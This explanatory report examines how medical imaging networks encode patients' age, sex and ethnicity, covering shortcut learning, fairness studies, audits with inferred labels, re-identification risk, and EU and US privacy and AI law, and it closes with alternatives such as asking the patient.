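Suppose that 40% of the older patients in a training set have a certain lung disease, compared with 10% of the younger ones, because most of the older patients came from a lung clinic and most of the younger ones from routine check-ups. A faint shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. A network that learns to recognise both the shadow and signs of age will give an older patient with the shadow a 67% probability of disease and a younger one 25%, so with a cut-off of 50% it will flag only the older patient.

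The signs of age are a shortcut here, because they predict the disease in the training data without being signs of it. At the hospital that supplied the data, both probabilities are correct and the shortcut improves overall accuracy, but the network misses younger patients who are ill. At another hospital, where 25% of both age groups have the disease, the correct probability would be 50% for both patients, but the network would still give 67% and 25%.

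A network can also have a good reason to respond to signs of age. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, gives the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that changes the optic disc, as ageing does. If removing information about age from the numbers a network computes from an image makes its glaucoma predictions worse, the network may have used age as a shortcut, or the removal may have also erased some signs of glaucoma.

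To tell these explanations apart, Sharma paired each patient who had a disease with a healthy person of the same sex and nearly the same age. Age and sex hardly predict the disease within such pairs, so removing them should lower accuracy only if they share an appearance with the disease. Before matching, removing age and sex lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.09 AUROC. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect, so shortcuts are the best explanation for the original losses. The dataset with the largest losses yielded only 79 pairs, which Sharma could match on age but not on sex.

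In the same dataset, retraining part of a model on local images nearly doubled how closely its glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes. The model's accuracy did not change, so checking accuracy alone would have missed this.

### The "Limits" study

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on a Boston collection of chest X-rays, varying the training method and settings. Each was trained to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or "no finding", the label for an X-ray without abnormalities. The researchers then compared how often the networks missed illness in different groups. For "no finding", a miss meant calling an ill patient healthy. Miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over differed by up to 30 percentage points.

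Networks that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding" (1 would be a perfect correlation), 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. The gaps varied between specialties. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports a gap of 43 points between age groups for a disease of the retina, but gaps below 2 points for skin images.

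The correlation doesn't prove that encoding causes the gaps, because some training settings might increase both. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a more direct test, in which developers train a network to encode a trait more or less strongly and see whether the gap changes.

Yang and colleagues also tested training methods designed to remove shortcuts. One of them, DANN, adds a second network trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal values, and adjusts the first network to make those predictions fail. Standard training produced a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest patients in diagnosing an enlarged heart. DANN and another method could close that gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

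The corrections had a drawback for "no finding", where networks with smaller fairness gaps differed more between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match true frequencies. The lung example shows why, because 67% and 25% are correct probabilities at the first hospital, and a method that moves them closer together to equalise missed cases makes them less accurate.

The corrected networks also didn't reliably stay fair at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested their networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate overall in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of trait and label, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

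A network trained on Stanford images wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate when tested at Stanford. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points.

The best evidence for removing demographic information comes from results at new hospitals. A developer who can't test at the new hospital has to choose a network using data from the original one. Across 42 combinations of collection, trait and label, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN also did best at new hospitals.

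### Distorting the images

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tested a method that, unlike DANN, doesn't require knowing each training patient's group. They randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped X-rays from the same Boston collection, hoping to disguise demographic traits more than disease. They then trained some networks on the distorted images to identify the traits and others to detect ten findings.

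| Trait | AUROC for identifying it, before → after | Gap in error rate, before → after | Gap in AUROC for findings, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.95 → 0.79 | 5.5 → 5.2 points | 0.040 → 0.035 |
| Age | 0.87 → 0.73 | 20.8 → 17.9 points | 0.114 → 0.125 |
| Sex | 0.99 → 0.99 | 2.7 → 2.1 points | 0.010 → 0.014 |

The average AUROC for the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724. The gaps in error rate shrank slightly, but the margins of error are so wide that chance could explain the changes. The gaps in AUROC for age and sex grew.

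The results for sex also fit poorly with the idea that the distortions worked by hiding demographics. The gap in error rate between men and women shrank by the largest proportion, but a network could still identify sex almost as well as before. Even in the distorted images, race was easier to identify than the findings were.

A hospital can try the method without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues also averaged an ordinary network's predictions over twelve distorted copies of each X-ray, which reduced the gaps in error rate by similar amounts.

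### The case against removing the information

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. They were responding to findings from Gichoya's and Glocker's groups, and wrote before the "Limits" study appeared.

Their first argument is about diseases that are more common in one group. If a network's numbers contain no information about a patient's group, its diagnoses can't contain any either, so it has to flag the same share of each group. A breast cancer model that flagged the same share of men as women would make many mistakes, and even a perfect diagnosis reveals something about a patient's sex. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that the error rates of the two groups must then add up to at least the difference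 in how common the disease is. In the lung example, where the disease affects 40% of one group and 10% of the other, that is at least 30 percentage points.

A developer could instead require the numbers to match only among patients with the same diagnosis. This avoids the first problem but can hide differences in severity. If patients in one group tend to arrive with more advanced disease, the network has to represent their severe cases like the other group's milder ones, and it will underestimate how ill some people are. Developers can equalise error rates without requiring the numbers to match.

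Removing demographic information from a network isn't enough to make it fair, because the result holds only for the data on which a developer checked it. Removal may also fail to produce equal treatment, since the network may have to process similar patients differently by group to make two different groups look alike in its internal representations.

Petersen and colleagues also see a possible benefit in implicit inference. A network could learn the bodily features that matter for a diagnosis on a continuous scale, which might suit a mixed-race or non-binary patient better than a recorded category. They acknowledge that this is idealised.

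### Evidence from erasing traits

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether ready-made image models use the patient characteristics they encode. They erased one characteristic at a time from the embeddings and measured how much worse a simple classifier became at detecting ten chest findings.

| Trait erased | AUROC for identifying it beforehand | Average loss in AUROC for the findings |
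|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest trait to identify but made almost no difference to the findings. Erasing race reduced the racial gap in AUROC only from 0.071 to 0.070. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had earlier found larger fairness gaps in one of the models, CheXzero, than among radiologists. Erasing race from CheXzero lowered its AUROC by only 0.0013, so its racial gap must have come mostly from something other than the simple use of race that this method can detect.

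These results support Petersen and colleagues, but the erasure removed only the information a linear classifier can use. A more flexible classifier could still identify sex afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.97.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a clear benefit from a similar kind of erasure on Stanford X-rays. With one image model, ill patients under 40 were called healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than those in the largest age group. Erasing age, sex and race together reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With another model, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Erasure also made the first model begin to disadvantage people aged 80 or over. It had missed illness slightly less often in this group, but afterwards missed it 3.5 points more often.

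The two studies measured different kinds of gap, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues measured AUROC within each group, which depends only on how the model ranks patients and so doesn't change if it scores everyone in the group too low. Askari and Golnari counted errors at a single cut-off for everyone, so low scores make the model miss more of the group's ill patients. Erasing age can correct the low scores without improving the ranking.

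In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models in Boston and at Stanford and found that racial gaps mostly follow this pattern. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC, though the tests could have missed moderate differences, of up to about 0.08 in Boston. But 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford had a significant racial difference in false alarms, typically 12 extra per 100 healthy X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford. In 64 of the 117 models, how well the model ranked patients differed significantly by age, so a new cut-off wouldn't be enough to fix the age gaps.

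Overall, the evidence favours measuring a model's errors in each group over trying to stop it from encoding demographics. Yang and colleagues' results still justify preferring the model that encodes less demographic information when two are equally accurate and nobody can test them at the new hospital. This is compatible with Petersen and colleagues' position, since they mainly object to removing the information completely. However, to measure errors by group or set a separate cut-off for each, a hospital has to know which group its patients belong to.

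### Auditing with inferred labels

When the true labels are missing, an auditor can use inferred ones. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much more often a model misses a disease in group A than in group B. Call the true miss rates *a* and *b*. The PPV here is the share of ill patients labelled A who belong to A, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the matching share for B. If labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors within each group, the auditor will measure these miss rates:

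labelled A: PPV × *a* + (1 − PPV) × *b*

labelled B: NPV × *b* + (1 − NPV) × *a*

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured gap = (*a* − *b*) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

If an estimator mislabelled 12.4% of each group, GigaPevt's error rate for ethnicity, a true gap of 15 points would look like this:

| Group A's share of ill patients | PPV | NPV | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 11.3 points |
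| 20% | 63.8% | 96.6% | 9.1 points |
| 5% | 27.1% | 99.3% | 4.0 points |

Random labelling errors therefore make a model look fairer than it is, especially towards small groups. They don't reverse the gap unless the labels are worse than guessing. An auditor who knows the PPV and NPV can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by PPV + NPV − 1. This correction also enlarges the margin of error, almost fourfold for the smallest group in the table.

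### When labelling errors depend on the illness

The formula fails if the patients the estimator mislabels are also unusually easy or hard to diagnose. This is likely when the estimator predicts age, because illness can make people look older.

Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients have a disease. Half of the younger ones are severely ill. The model misses 10% of these severe cases and 30% of the milder ones, so it misses 20% of younger patients overall. It misses 25% of older patients, a true gap of 5 percentage points. The age estimator labels 200 of the severely ill younger patients "older" and everyone else correctly.

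The 800 patients labelled "younger" now include fewer of the easy cases. The model misses 180 of these 800 patients and 270 of the 1,200 labelled "older", which is 22.5% of each group. The audit therefore finds no gap, although the formula would have predicted one of about 4 points.

A shortcut can instead make an audit that uses inferred ages exaggerate the gap between real age groups. If a diagnostic model responds to how old a chest looks, it will treat a 50-year-old with an old-looking chest as it treats older patients. An estimator that infers age from the same X-ray will probably label that patient "older" too, so the inferred groups will match the model's behaviour better than the true ones do.

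The same problem arises in lending, where US lenders often don't know an applicant's race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) analyses the common practice of assigning people to a group when their estimated probability of belonging to it passes a threshold. Earlier studies had found that this tends to overstate disparities, although the simple formula predicts otherwise. In a test on mortgage data with location as the only clue to race, the estimated disparity depended heavily on the exact threshold. Labelling errors were unlikely to be independent of the outcome, because location can affect a loan decision for reasons other than race.

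The paper proposes a weighted estimate that avoids the threshold. A person with a 70% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. This keeps the uncertainty that a single label discards, but the estimate can still be biased, and the probabilities have to be well calibrated. When a face classifier outputs 70% for patients in hospital beds, it may be correct much less than 70% of the time.

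*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) cites a proof by Awasthi and colleagues that a more accurate estimator doesn't necessarily give a better measurement of a gap in detection rates. In the example above, the age estimator was right for 90% of patients and hid the 5-point gap completely. An estimator that was right for only 87.6%, with random errors, would have shown a gap of 3.8 points.

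An auditor can't tell from the inferred labels alone which kind of errors they contain. Asking some of the patients which group they belong to would let the auditor compare the model's misses among correctly and incorrectly labelled people. The answers would also give a direct but rough measurement of the gap in miss rates between groups. With 1,000 ill patients split evenly between two groups, and a model that misses about 20% of them, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. Inferred labels for 100,000 patients would give a much narrower margin, but it wouldn't account for errors in the labels.

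## What do privacy and the law say about inferring what a patient did not disclose?

An auditor who infers patients' ethnicity creates information that some of them may have chosen not to give. Dean and Ruddle found that staff had coded about half of the missing ethnicities in English emergency records as refusals. A program that filled those blanks from photographs would override the choice of patients who had declined to answer, as well as supply an answer for patients nobody had asked.

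### Three different harms

Suppose a woman shows a telehealth assistant a rash on her cheek over video. She describes her symptoms but skips the questions about age, sex and ethnicity. The assistant estimates from the video that she is 62, female and South Asian, and uses this in its answer.

Anyone who obtains a copy of the video can try to identify the patient by comparing her face with named photographs online, and she can't change her face as she could a leaked password. This risk exists even if the assistant never estimates anything about her. It lasts longer if the software stores a template of her face to recognise her next time, as GigaPevt does for its users.

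The estimates can also give the company information that the patient withheld, such as her ethnicity, when she agreed only to show a rash. A wrong estimate may affect her care without her knowing that there is anything to correct. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* points out that signs of gender-transition treatment in an image may themselves disclose something sensitive. A program could also reveal that a patient is transgender by labeling her male when her record lists her as female.

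Software can then copy a single line such as "62, female, South Asian" into her health record, and from there into an insurance claim, a research dataset or another model's prompt. Deleting the video won't remove those copies.

A safeguard against one of these harms may do nothing about another. If the assistant runs the estimation on her phone, the image of her face never reaches the company's servers, but the software still infers the information she left unanswered.

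### How inferred values weaken de-identification

Before hospitals publish images for research, they remove names, record numbers and other details that identify a patient directly. They may also remove indirect identifiers such as age, sex and race, which many people share but which can identify someone when combined. The task group advises publishers to consider whether software could recover these traits from the image. For example, a network can estimate age from the heart and aorta in a chest X-ray even after the age field is deleted from the file.

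If an intruder knows that a patient is one of *n* people with the same traits, the chance of picking the right person is:

risk = 1 ÷ *n*

The task group describes 0.09 (a group of about 11 people) as a common limit for this risk, and 0.05 (about 20 people) for more sensitive collections.

Suppose two intruders know that a chest X-ray came from a town of 20,000 people, half of them women, with equal numbers at every age from 0 to 79. The patient is a 62-year-old woman from an ethnic group that makes up 5% of the town. One intruder knows her exact age, sex and ethnicity, while the other has only estimates from the X-ray and searches five years either side of the estimated age.

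| Clue added | Candidates left, exact details | Candidates left, estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Sex | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Age | 125 | 1,375 |
| Ethnicity | about 6 | about 69 |

The exact details give a risk of about 16%, well above either limit. Estimates that were always right would give a risk of 1.4%. But the ready-made predictor that Bhosale and colleagues tried on Boston X-rays would get sex right for about 88% of people and age to within five years for about 43%. If an ethnicity estimate were right for 90% of people and the errors were independent, the woman would be among the 69 candidates about a third of the time, and the intruder's chance of picking her would be about 0.5%.

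That is still about 100 times the chance without the estimates, and other clues can raise it much further. If the X-ray shows a pacemaker and the intruder learns that only two of the 69 candidates have one, the chance rises to about 17%.

People in small groups face the most risk. If the woman belonged to a group that made up 80% of the town, the estimates would leave about 1,100 candidates.

Publishers sometimes replace a patient's exact age with a range. The task group compares such ranges with the typical error of age estimates from adult brain scans, which is four or five years. An estimate from a scan adds little if the file already gives the patient's age as "60 to 69", but it restores much of the lost information if the publisher has removed age altogether.

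Removing more information can also keep researchers from checking models for bias, which requires patients' age, sex and race. The task group notes that precise location adds a lot of risk and that imaging research often doesn't need it. In the example, hiding the town would protect the woman far more than hiding her sex.

### When the image itself identifies the patient

An intruder may not need demographics to identify a patient. Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, trained a network on 227,004 photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from a long-running study in Rotterdam. The network turns each photograph into 512 numbers, which are similar for pictures of the same eye. Given a new photograph, it ranked the matching eye first 99.7% of the time, from an average of about 4,400 eyes. On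 British and American collections not used in training, the rates were 97.2% and 97.6%.

The researchers then tested what other information the numbers contain. Simple classifiers predicted ethnicity with an AUROC of 0.933, age by decade with 0.751 and sex with 0.704. About 97% of the study's participants are European, so the ethnicity figure is probably based on only about 40 non-European eyes among the 1,392 in the test. Vargas Quiros and colleagues describe the demographic information as weak overall. They suspect that the network uses retinal pigment, which varies with ethnicity, as one clue to identity. A hospital that shared these numbers instead of photographs would still share some information about its patients' ethnicity.

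An intruder could identify the patient in a photograph only with a second collection that links retinal images to names. The researchers consider such an attack highly unlikely at present, though they acknowledge that medical data can leak. They are giving the model only to verified users who sign a licence.

The same technique can protect patients by catching misfiled images. It helped an expert find 363 photographs in the Rotterdam test set that had been filed under the wrong eye or person. A hospital could use it without estimating anyone's age, sex or ethnicity, and it could detect a mix-up between two patients of the same sex, which an alert based on sex would miss.

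Head scans carry a similar risk because software can reconstruct a face from them. The task group cites experiments in which the success rate for matching MRI scans to photographs rose from 83% in 2019 to 98% in 2022. But those experiments compared small sets of people, and in 2023 the task group knew of no successful attack of this kind on public head scans.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats ethnicity differently from age and sex. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including data revealing racial or ethnic origin, data concerning health, and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. Age and sex are not on the list. A photograph counts as biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows unique identification, so recognising a returning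 user involves biometric data, but estimating her age generally doesn't.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that inferred facts can count as sensitive data. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), it added that the ban on processing sensitive data applies regardless of whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. An ethnicity estimated from a face would therefore be sensitive data even if the estimate was wrong.

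The GDPR's preamble counts information collected while providing health care as health data. Once the telehealth assistant stores "62, female" beside its notes on the rash, the age and sex probably fall under Article 9, as ethnicity already does.

The company then needs an exception. Explicit consent is one, but it has to be specific, so a box marked "analyse my video" probably wouldn't cover an estimate of the woman's ethnicity. Another exception covers data that is necessary for diagnosis or treatment, if the person responsible is bound by professional secrecy. An assistant that works without a clinician may not qualify. A company that could ask the woman her age will also struggle to show that it needs to estimate it. For an unconscious patient, a hospital could rely on the exception for protecting someone's vital interests.

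Even when data is less sensitive, companies may collect only what they need. In January 2025 the Court ruled against a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets (C-394/23). A medical assistant has a better reason to collect a patient's sex, though not for every question.

The woman could ask the company for a copy of its estimates and have wrong ones corrected. It is less clear whether Article 9 covers an image when nobody has made an estimate from it. If any image from which software *could* infer ethnicity counted as sensitive, nearly every photograph of a face would qualify, including those that developers use to train estimators.

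### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 distinguishes ethnicity from age and sex more sharply. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover inferring age or sex. Fines for violating it can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

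An assistant that labels the woman South Asian from her face appears to fall within the ban. Calling the label "ethnicity" instead of "race" probably wouldn't help. The ban has no medical exemption, unlike the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, which exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, according to the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A hospital could therefore have a valid reason under the GDPR to process an unconscious patient's data and still break the Act by estimating the patient's ethnicity from a photograph.

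One exception covers labelling and filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. DATUREX's *Recital 30*, a copy of the relevant part of the Act's preamble, gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example. The exception fits a project such as Skinmap, which labels a collection to find out which groups are scarce, better than it fits an assistant that labels one person to advise her. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also accept sorting patients' images by skin or eye colour for medical diagnosis. A dermatology program would therefore be at less legal risk if it estimated skin colour, which may be what it needs anyway.

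The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes systems that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The company might argue that estimating ethnicity is ancillary to its health service, but it would have trouble arguing that the estimate is strictly necessary when it could ask the patient.

Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply the ban to medicine. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding and calls for an assessment of each case. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced enforcement of the Act's prohibitions. A network that encodes race while detecting pneumonia is probably outside the ban, because it doesn't assign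 the patient to a racial category.

Other parts of the Act apply to permitted systems, on dates that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July.

| Applies from | Rule | Age and sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring race from biometric data | not covered | covered |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that a biometric categorisation system is in use | covered | covered |
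| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for permitted biometric categorisation | unclear | covered |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for medical devices that need outside assessment | covered | covered |

The woman should therefore already be told that the assistant is sorting her by age and sex. High-risk systems will have to meet further requirements, including documented accuracy, controls on training data and human oversight.

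The entry is marked "unclear" because the Act's wording is inconsistent. SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces the list of high-risk uses, which includes categorisation by inferred "sensitive or protected attributes". Age and sex could both qualify, because EU discrimination law protects them. But the Act's preamble ties this class to the sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR, which doesn't list age or sex. The same annex excludes software that only confirms a person's claimed identity. An alert that estimates sex to catch a misfiled scan might therefore be high-risk, even though one that matches retinas isn't.

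Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an outside body under EU medical device law, so the 2028 rules would cover the assistant whatever traits it inferred. The details could still change, because the European Union has told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that the AI Act's requirements can be relaxed. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems.

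A system that reaches the market before its deadline is exempt from the high-risk rules until the developer significantly changes the system's design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The ban on inferring race has no such grace period.

The July changes also added Article 4a, which lets hospitals, as well as developers, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Auditors can't avoid these conditions by guessing patients' ethnicity instead of asking, because the Court treats the guess as sensitive data too.

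### US federal law

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. It lets a hospital use patient information for treatment without asking permission each time. If a hospital ran the assistant, the hospital could generally use it to estimate the woman's age, sex and ethnicity for her care, and HIPAA would protect the estimates like the rest of her record. If a software company sold the assistant directly to her, HIPAA usually wouldn't apply, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead users about their health data.

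HIPAA restricts age more than sex or ethnicity when a hospital shares de-identified data. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including biometric identifiers and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". It must group all ages over 89 together, but it can leave in younger ages, sex and ethnicity. It can't use this method if it knows that the remaining information could identify someone. Instead of using safe harbor, the hospital can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. A careful expert would consider traits that software can infer from the image when assessing that risk.

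It is unsettled which medical images count as "comparable" to a photograph of a face. The task group found no established answer for faces reconstructed from head scans. Vargas Quiros and colleagues note that the status of retinal images is also uncertain, and cite a 2026 appeal by the American Society of Retina Specialists against a research policy that would restrict sharing them.

Discrimination law treats age, sex and ethnicity alike. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule (45 CFR 92.210) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination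 each one poses.

The rule doesn't forbid such inputs. A hospital could let the assistant use an estimated age or ethnicity, but it would have to consider what happens to patients when the estimate is wrong. The duty to look for risky tools is harder to apply to implicit inference, because a chest X-ray model may have no input that measures race. The hospital still mustn't discriminate through its use of that model.

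In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule to the extent that it treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. The ruling left the duties on race, age and other sex discrimination in place. Transgender patients lost the rule's protection against gender identity discrimination, and face classifiers mislabel them unusually often.

### State biometric laws

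The best-known state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires a company to get a person's written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. Its definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs and demographic data, so an estimated age, sex or ethnicity isn't a biometric identifier in itself.

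The law also exempts information captured from a patient in a health-care setting, information collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, and X-rays and other diagnostic images. A hospital's assistant would probably be exempt. It is less certain that someone using a consumer app at home, with no clinician involved, is a patient in a health-care setting. In *Vo v. VSP Retail Development* (2020), one federal judge in Illinois read the exemption broadly and applied it to a website that scanned shoppers' faces so they could try on glasses.

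Courts may also ask whether the scan can identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law doesn't cover face data that can't identify a person. That reasoning might help an assistant that estimates age and immediately discards its measurements, but it wouldn't help one that stores a template to recognise its users.

Texas requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose. Its law has no general exemption for health care, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. As in Illinois, the law regulates the scan itself, so it applies in the same way whether the scan is used to infer age, sex or ethnicity.

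Washington's My Health My Data Act covers much of what HIPAA leaves out. It protects biometric data and information about a person's health, including health information an algorithm infers from other data. It doesn't list age, sex or ethnicity, so protection for the estimates would depend on their link to the woman's rash. A consumer app needs her consent to collect health data unless the data is necessary for a service she requested, and she can ask the company to delete it. The Act exempts information that HIPAA protects. HIPAA lets her ask a hospital to correct her record but gives her no right to have an accurate estimate deleted.

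## What should a system do when the value is missing?

Most of these legal difficulties arise when software infers something the patient hasn't disclosed, so asking the patient is the simplest way to avoid them.

### Ask the patient or a companion

Asking the patient takes a few seconds, and most people know their date of birth. Even patients without documents can often answer. At the Brazilian trauma centre, 13 of the 36 women who remained unidentified had given staff their own details.

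The system should ask for the fact that the decision depends on. For the head-injury rule, that fact is whether the patient is 65 or over, which someone may be willing to say even if they don't want to give their birth date. For sex, the useful question is often about anatomy. HL7, which publishes the most widely used standards for exchanging health records, gives "Does the patient have a prostate?" as an example of a question that software can put to a clinician who orders a test.

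Developers can't always tell whether a calculator needs a patient's sex or gender. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* reviewed tools on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators. In about a fifth of them, a field's label didn't match its options, such as a "gender" field with the options "male" and "female". For more than a quarter of the tools, the original research papers used "sex" and "gender" interchangeably.

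A parent or spouse can usually supply a birth date but is less reliable on ethnicity and gender, which depend on how the patient identifies. HL7 accepts gender identity only from the person concerned and recommends "unknown" for a new patient who can't communicate. *When algorithms infer gender* cites research showing that clinicians who record a patient's gender identity themselves can also make errors, through misunderstanding or personal bias. The record should therefore show who answered, or that the patient declined. If the patient declined, the system shouldn't estimate the value.

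### Find the record

When a patient can't answer and has no companion, staff can look for an identity card or a medical profile on the patient's phone. Facial recognition is a newer option. In 2022, Misra and colleagues tested an app in Miami that compares a patient's face with photographs of enrolled people.

Ninety firefighter-paramedics each treated an actor playing an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease and sepsis from a urinary infection. The actor answered "I don't know" to every question about identity. All the paramedics had three minutes of training and a tablet with the app, which they could choose whether to use. The researchers randomly assigned 48 of them to patients whose photographs and invented medical records were in the app's database, and 42 to patients who weren't in it.

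| Outcome | Patient in the database | Patient not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the patient | 83.3% | 21.4% |
| Found important medical information | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| Chose the patient's preferred hospital | 56.3% | 23.8% |

Treatment didn't differ significantly between the groups because the paramedics followed their usual sepsis protocol in both. That protocol didn't include antibiotics, so knowing about the patient's penicillin allergy couldn't change what they did.

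The trial measured the benefit of having a record, not how reliably the app recognises faces. Every patient in the first group had enrolled, which many real patients won't have done, and none had burns or facial injuries. The outcome measure was also imprecise, because paramedics reported for themselves whether they had identified the patient. Nine in the second group said they had, although the app had found no match.

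A false match could be worse than no match, because the paramedic would see a stranger's allergies and medicines. Misra and colleagues cite earlier clinical tests in which facial recognition had a specificity of 96.7%. If that figure applied to people who aren't enrolled, the software would match about one in 30 of them to someone else. The app shows the enrolled photograph beside the new one so the paramedic can compare them.

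Correctly matching a patient's face to their record recovers the recorded birth date and everything else on file, such as a penicillin allergy. An age estimator given the same photograph could only guess the patient's age, might be several years out, and could not reveal the allergy. Matching requires a database of faces that patients have agreed to join, which carries the privacy risks of any such collection.

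Photographs can also help staff check that a record belongs to the right person. Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs*, describe a camera they mounted on portable X-ray machines at a hospital in Atlanta. It photographs the patient when the X-ray is taken, and the radiologist can compare the picture with those from earlier visits. In three experiments with simulated mix-ups, observers caught 12.5%, 0% and 31% of the mix-ups without photographs, and 64%, 94.4% and 77% with them. In the hospital itself, a trainee noticed that photographs filed under one name showed two different women. The method needs no estimate of age or sex, so it could also expose a swap between two patients of similar age and the same sex.

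### Measure what the demographic stands in for

Doctors sometimes use a demographic value as a substitute for something they could measure. The equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine uses sex largely as a substitute for muscle mass, because muscle produces creatinine. Cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function, depends much less on muscle.

For a creatinine level of 0.9 or more, the equation gives a woman a result about 25% lower than it gives a man of the same age. With the standard cystatin C equation, the difference is only 7%. A 60-year-old with a cystatin C level of 1.0 milligram per litre would get a result of 78 if male and 72 if female. Both are well above the diagnostic threshold of 60, so the doctor could interpret the result without knowing the patient's sex.

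Testing cystatin C also makes race less of a problem. According to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, race was not associated with how accurately equations based on cystatin C predict kidney function. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that the 2021 equation that combines cystatin C with creatinine agrees better with measured kidney function than the one based on creatinine alone.

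Cystatin C costs more than creatinine, and steroids and thyroid disease can distort the result. The equations still include age and sex. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* adds that the patient groups used to develop them typically excluded people with cancer.

Other, cheaper measurements can sometimes replace the missing value. Before prescribing a drug that could harm a fetus, a doctor learns more from a pregnancy test than from any sex label. British guidance on obesity also uses the ratio of waist to height, with the same thresholds for both sexes and all ethnic groups, so a tape measure can replace a guess about ethnicity. But no measurement can replace age in a dosing rule based on years since birth.

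### Record the sex that applies to each test

A hospital can also fill in the sex parameter for clinical use, a field that records which sex-specific values suit a patient for a particular test. McClure and colleagues described it in 2021 as "sex for clinical use". HL7 allows the entries "female-typical", "male-typical", "specified" and "unknown".

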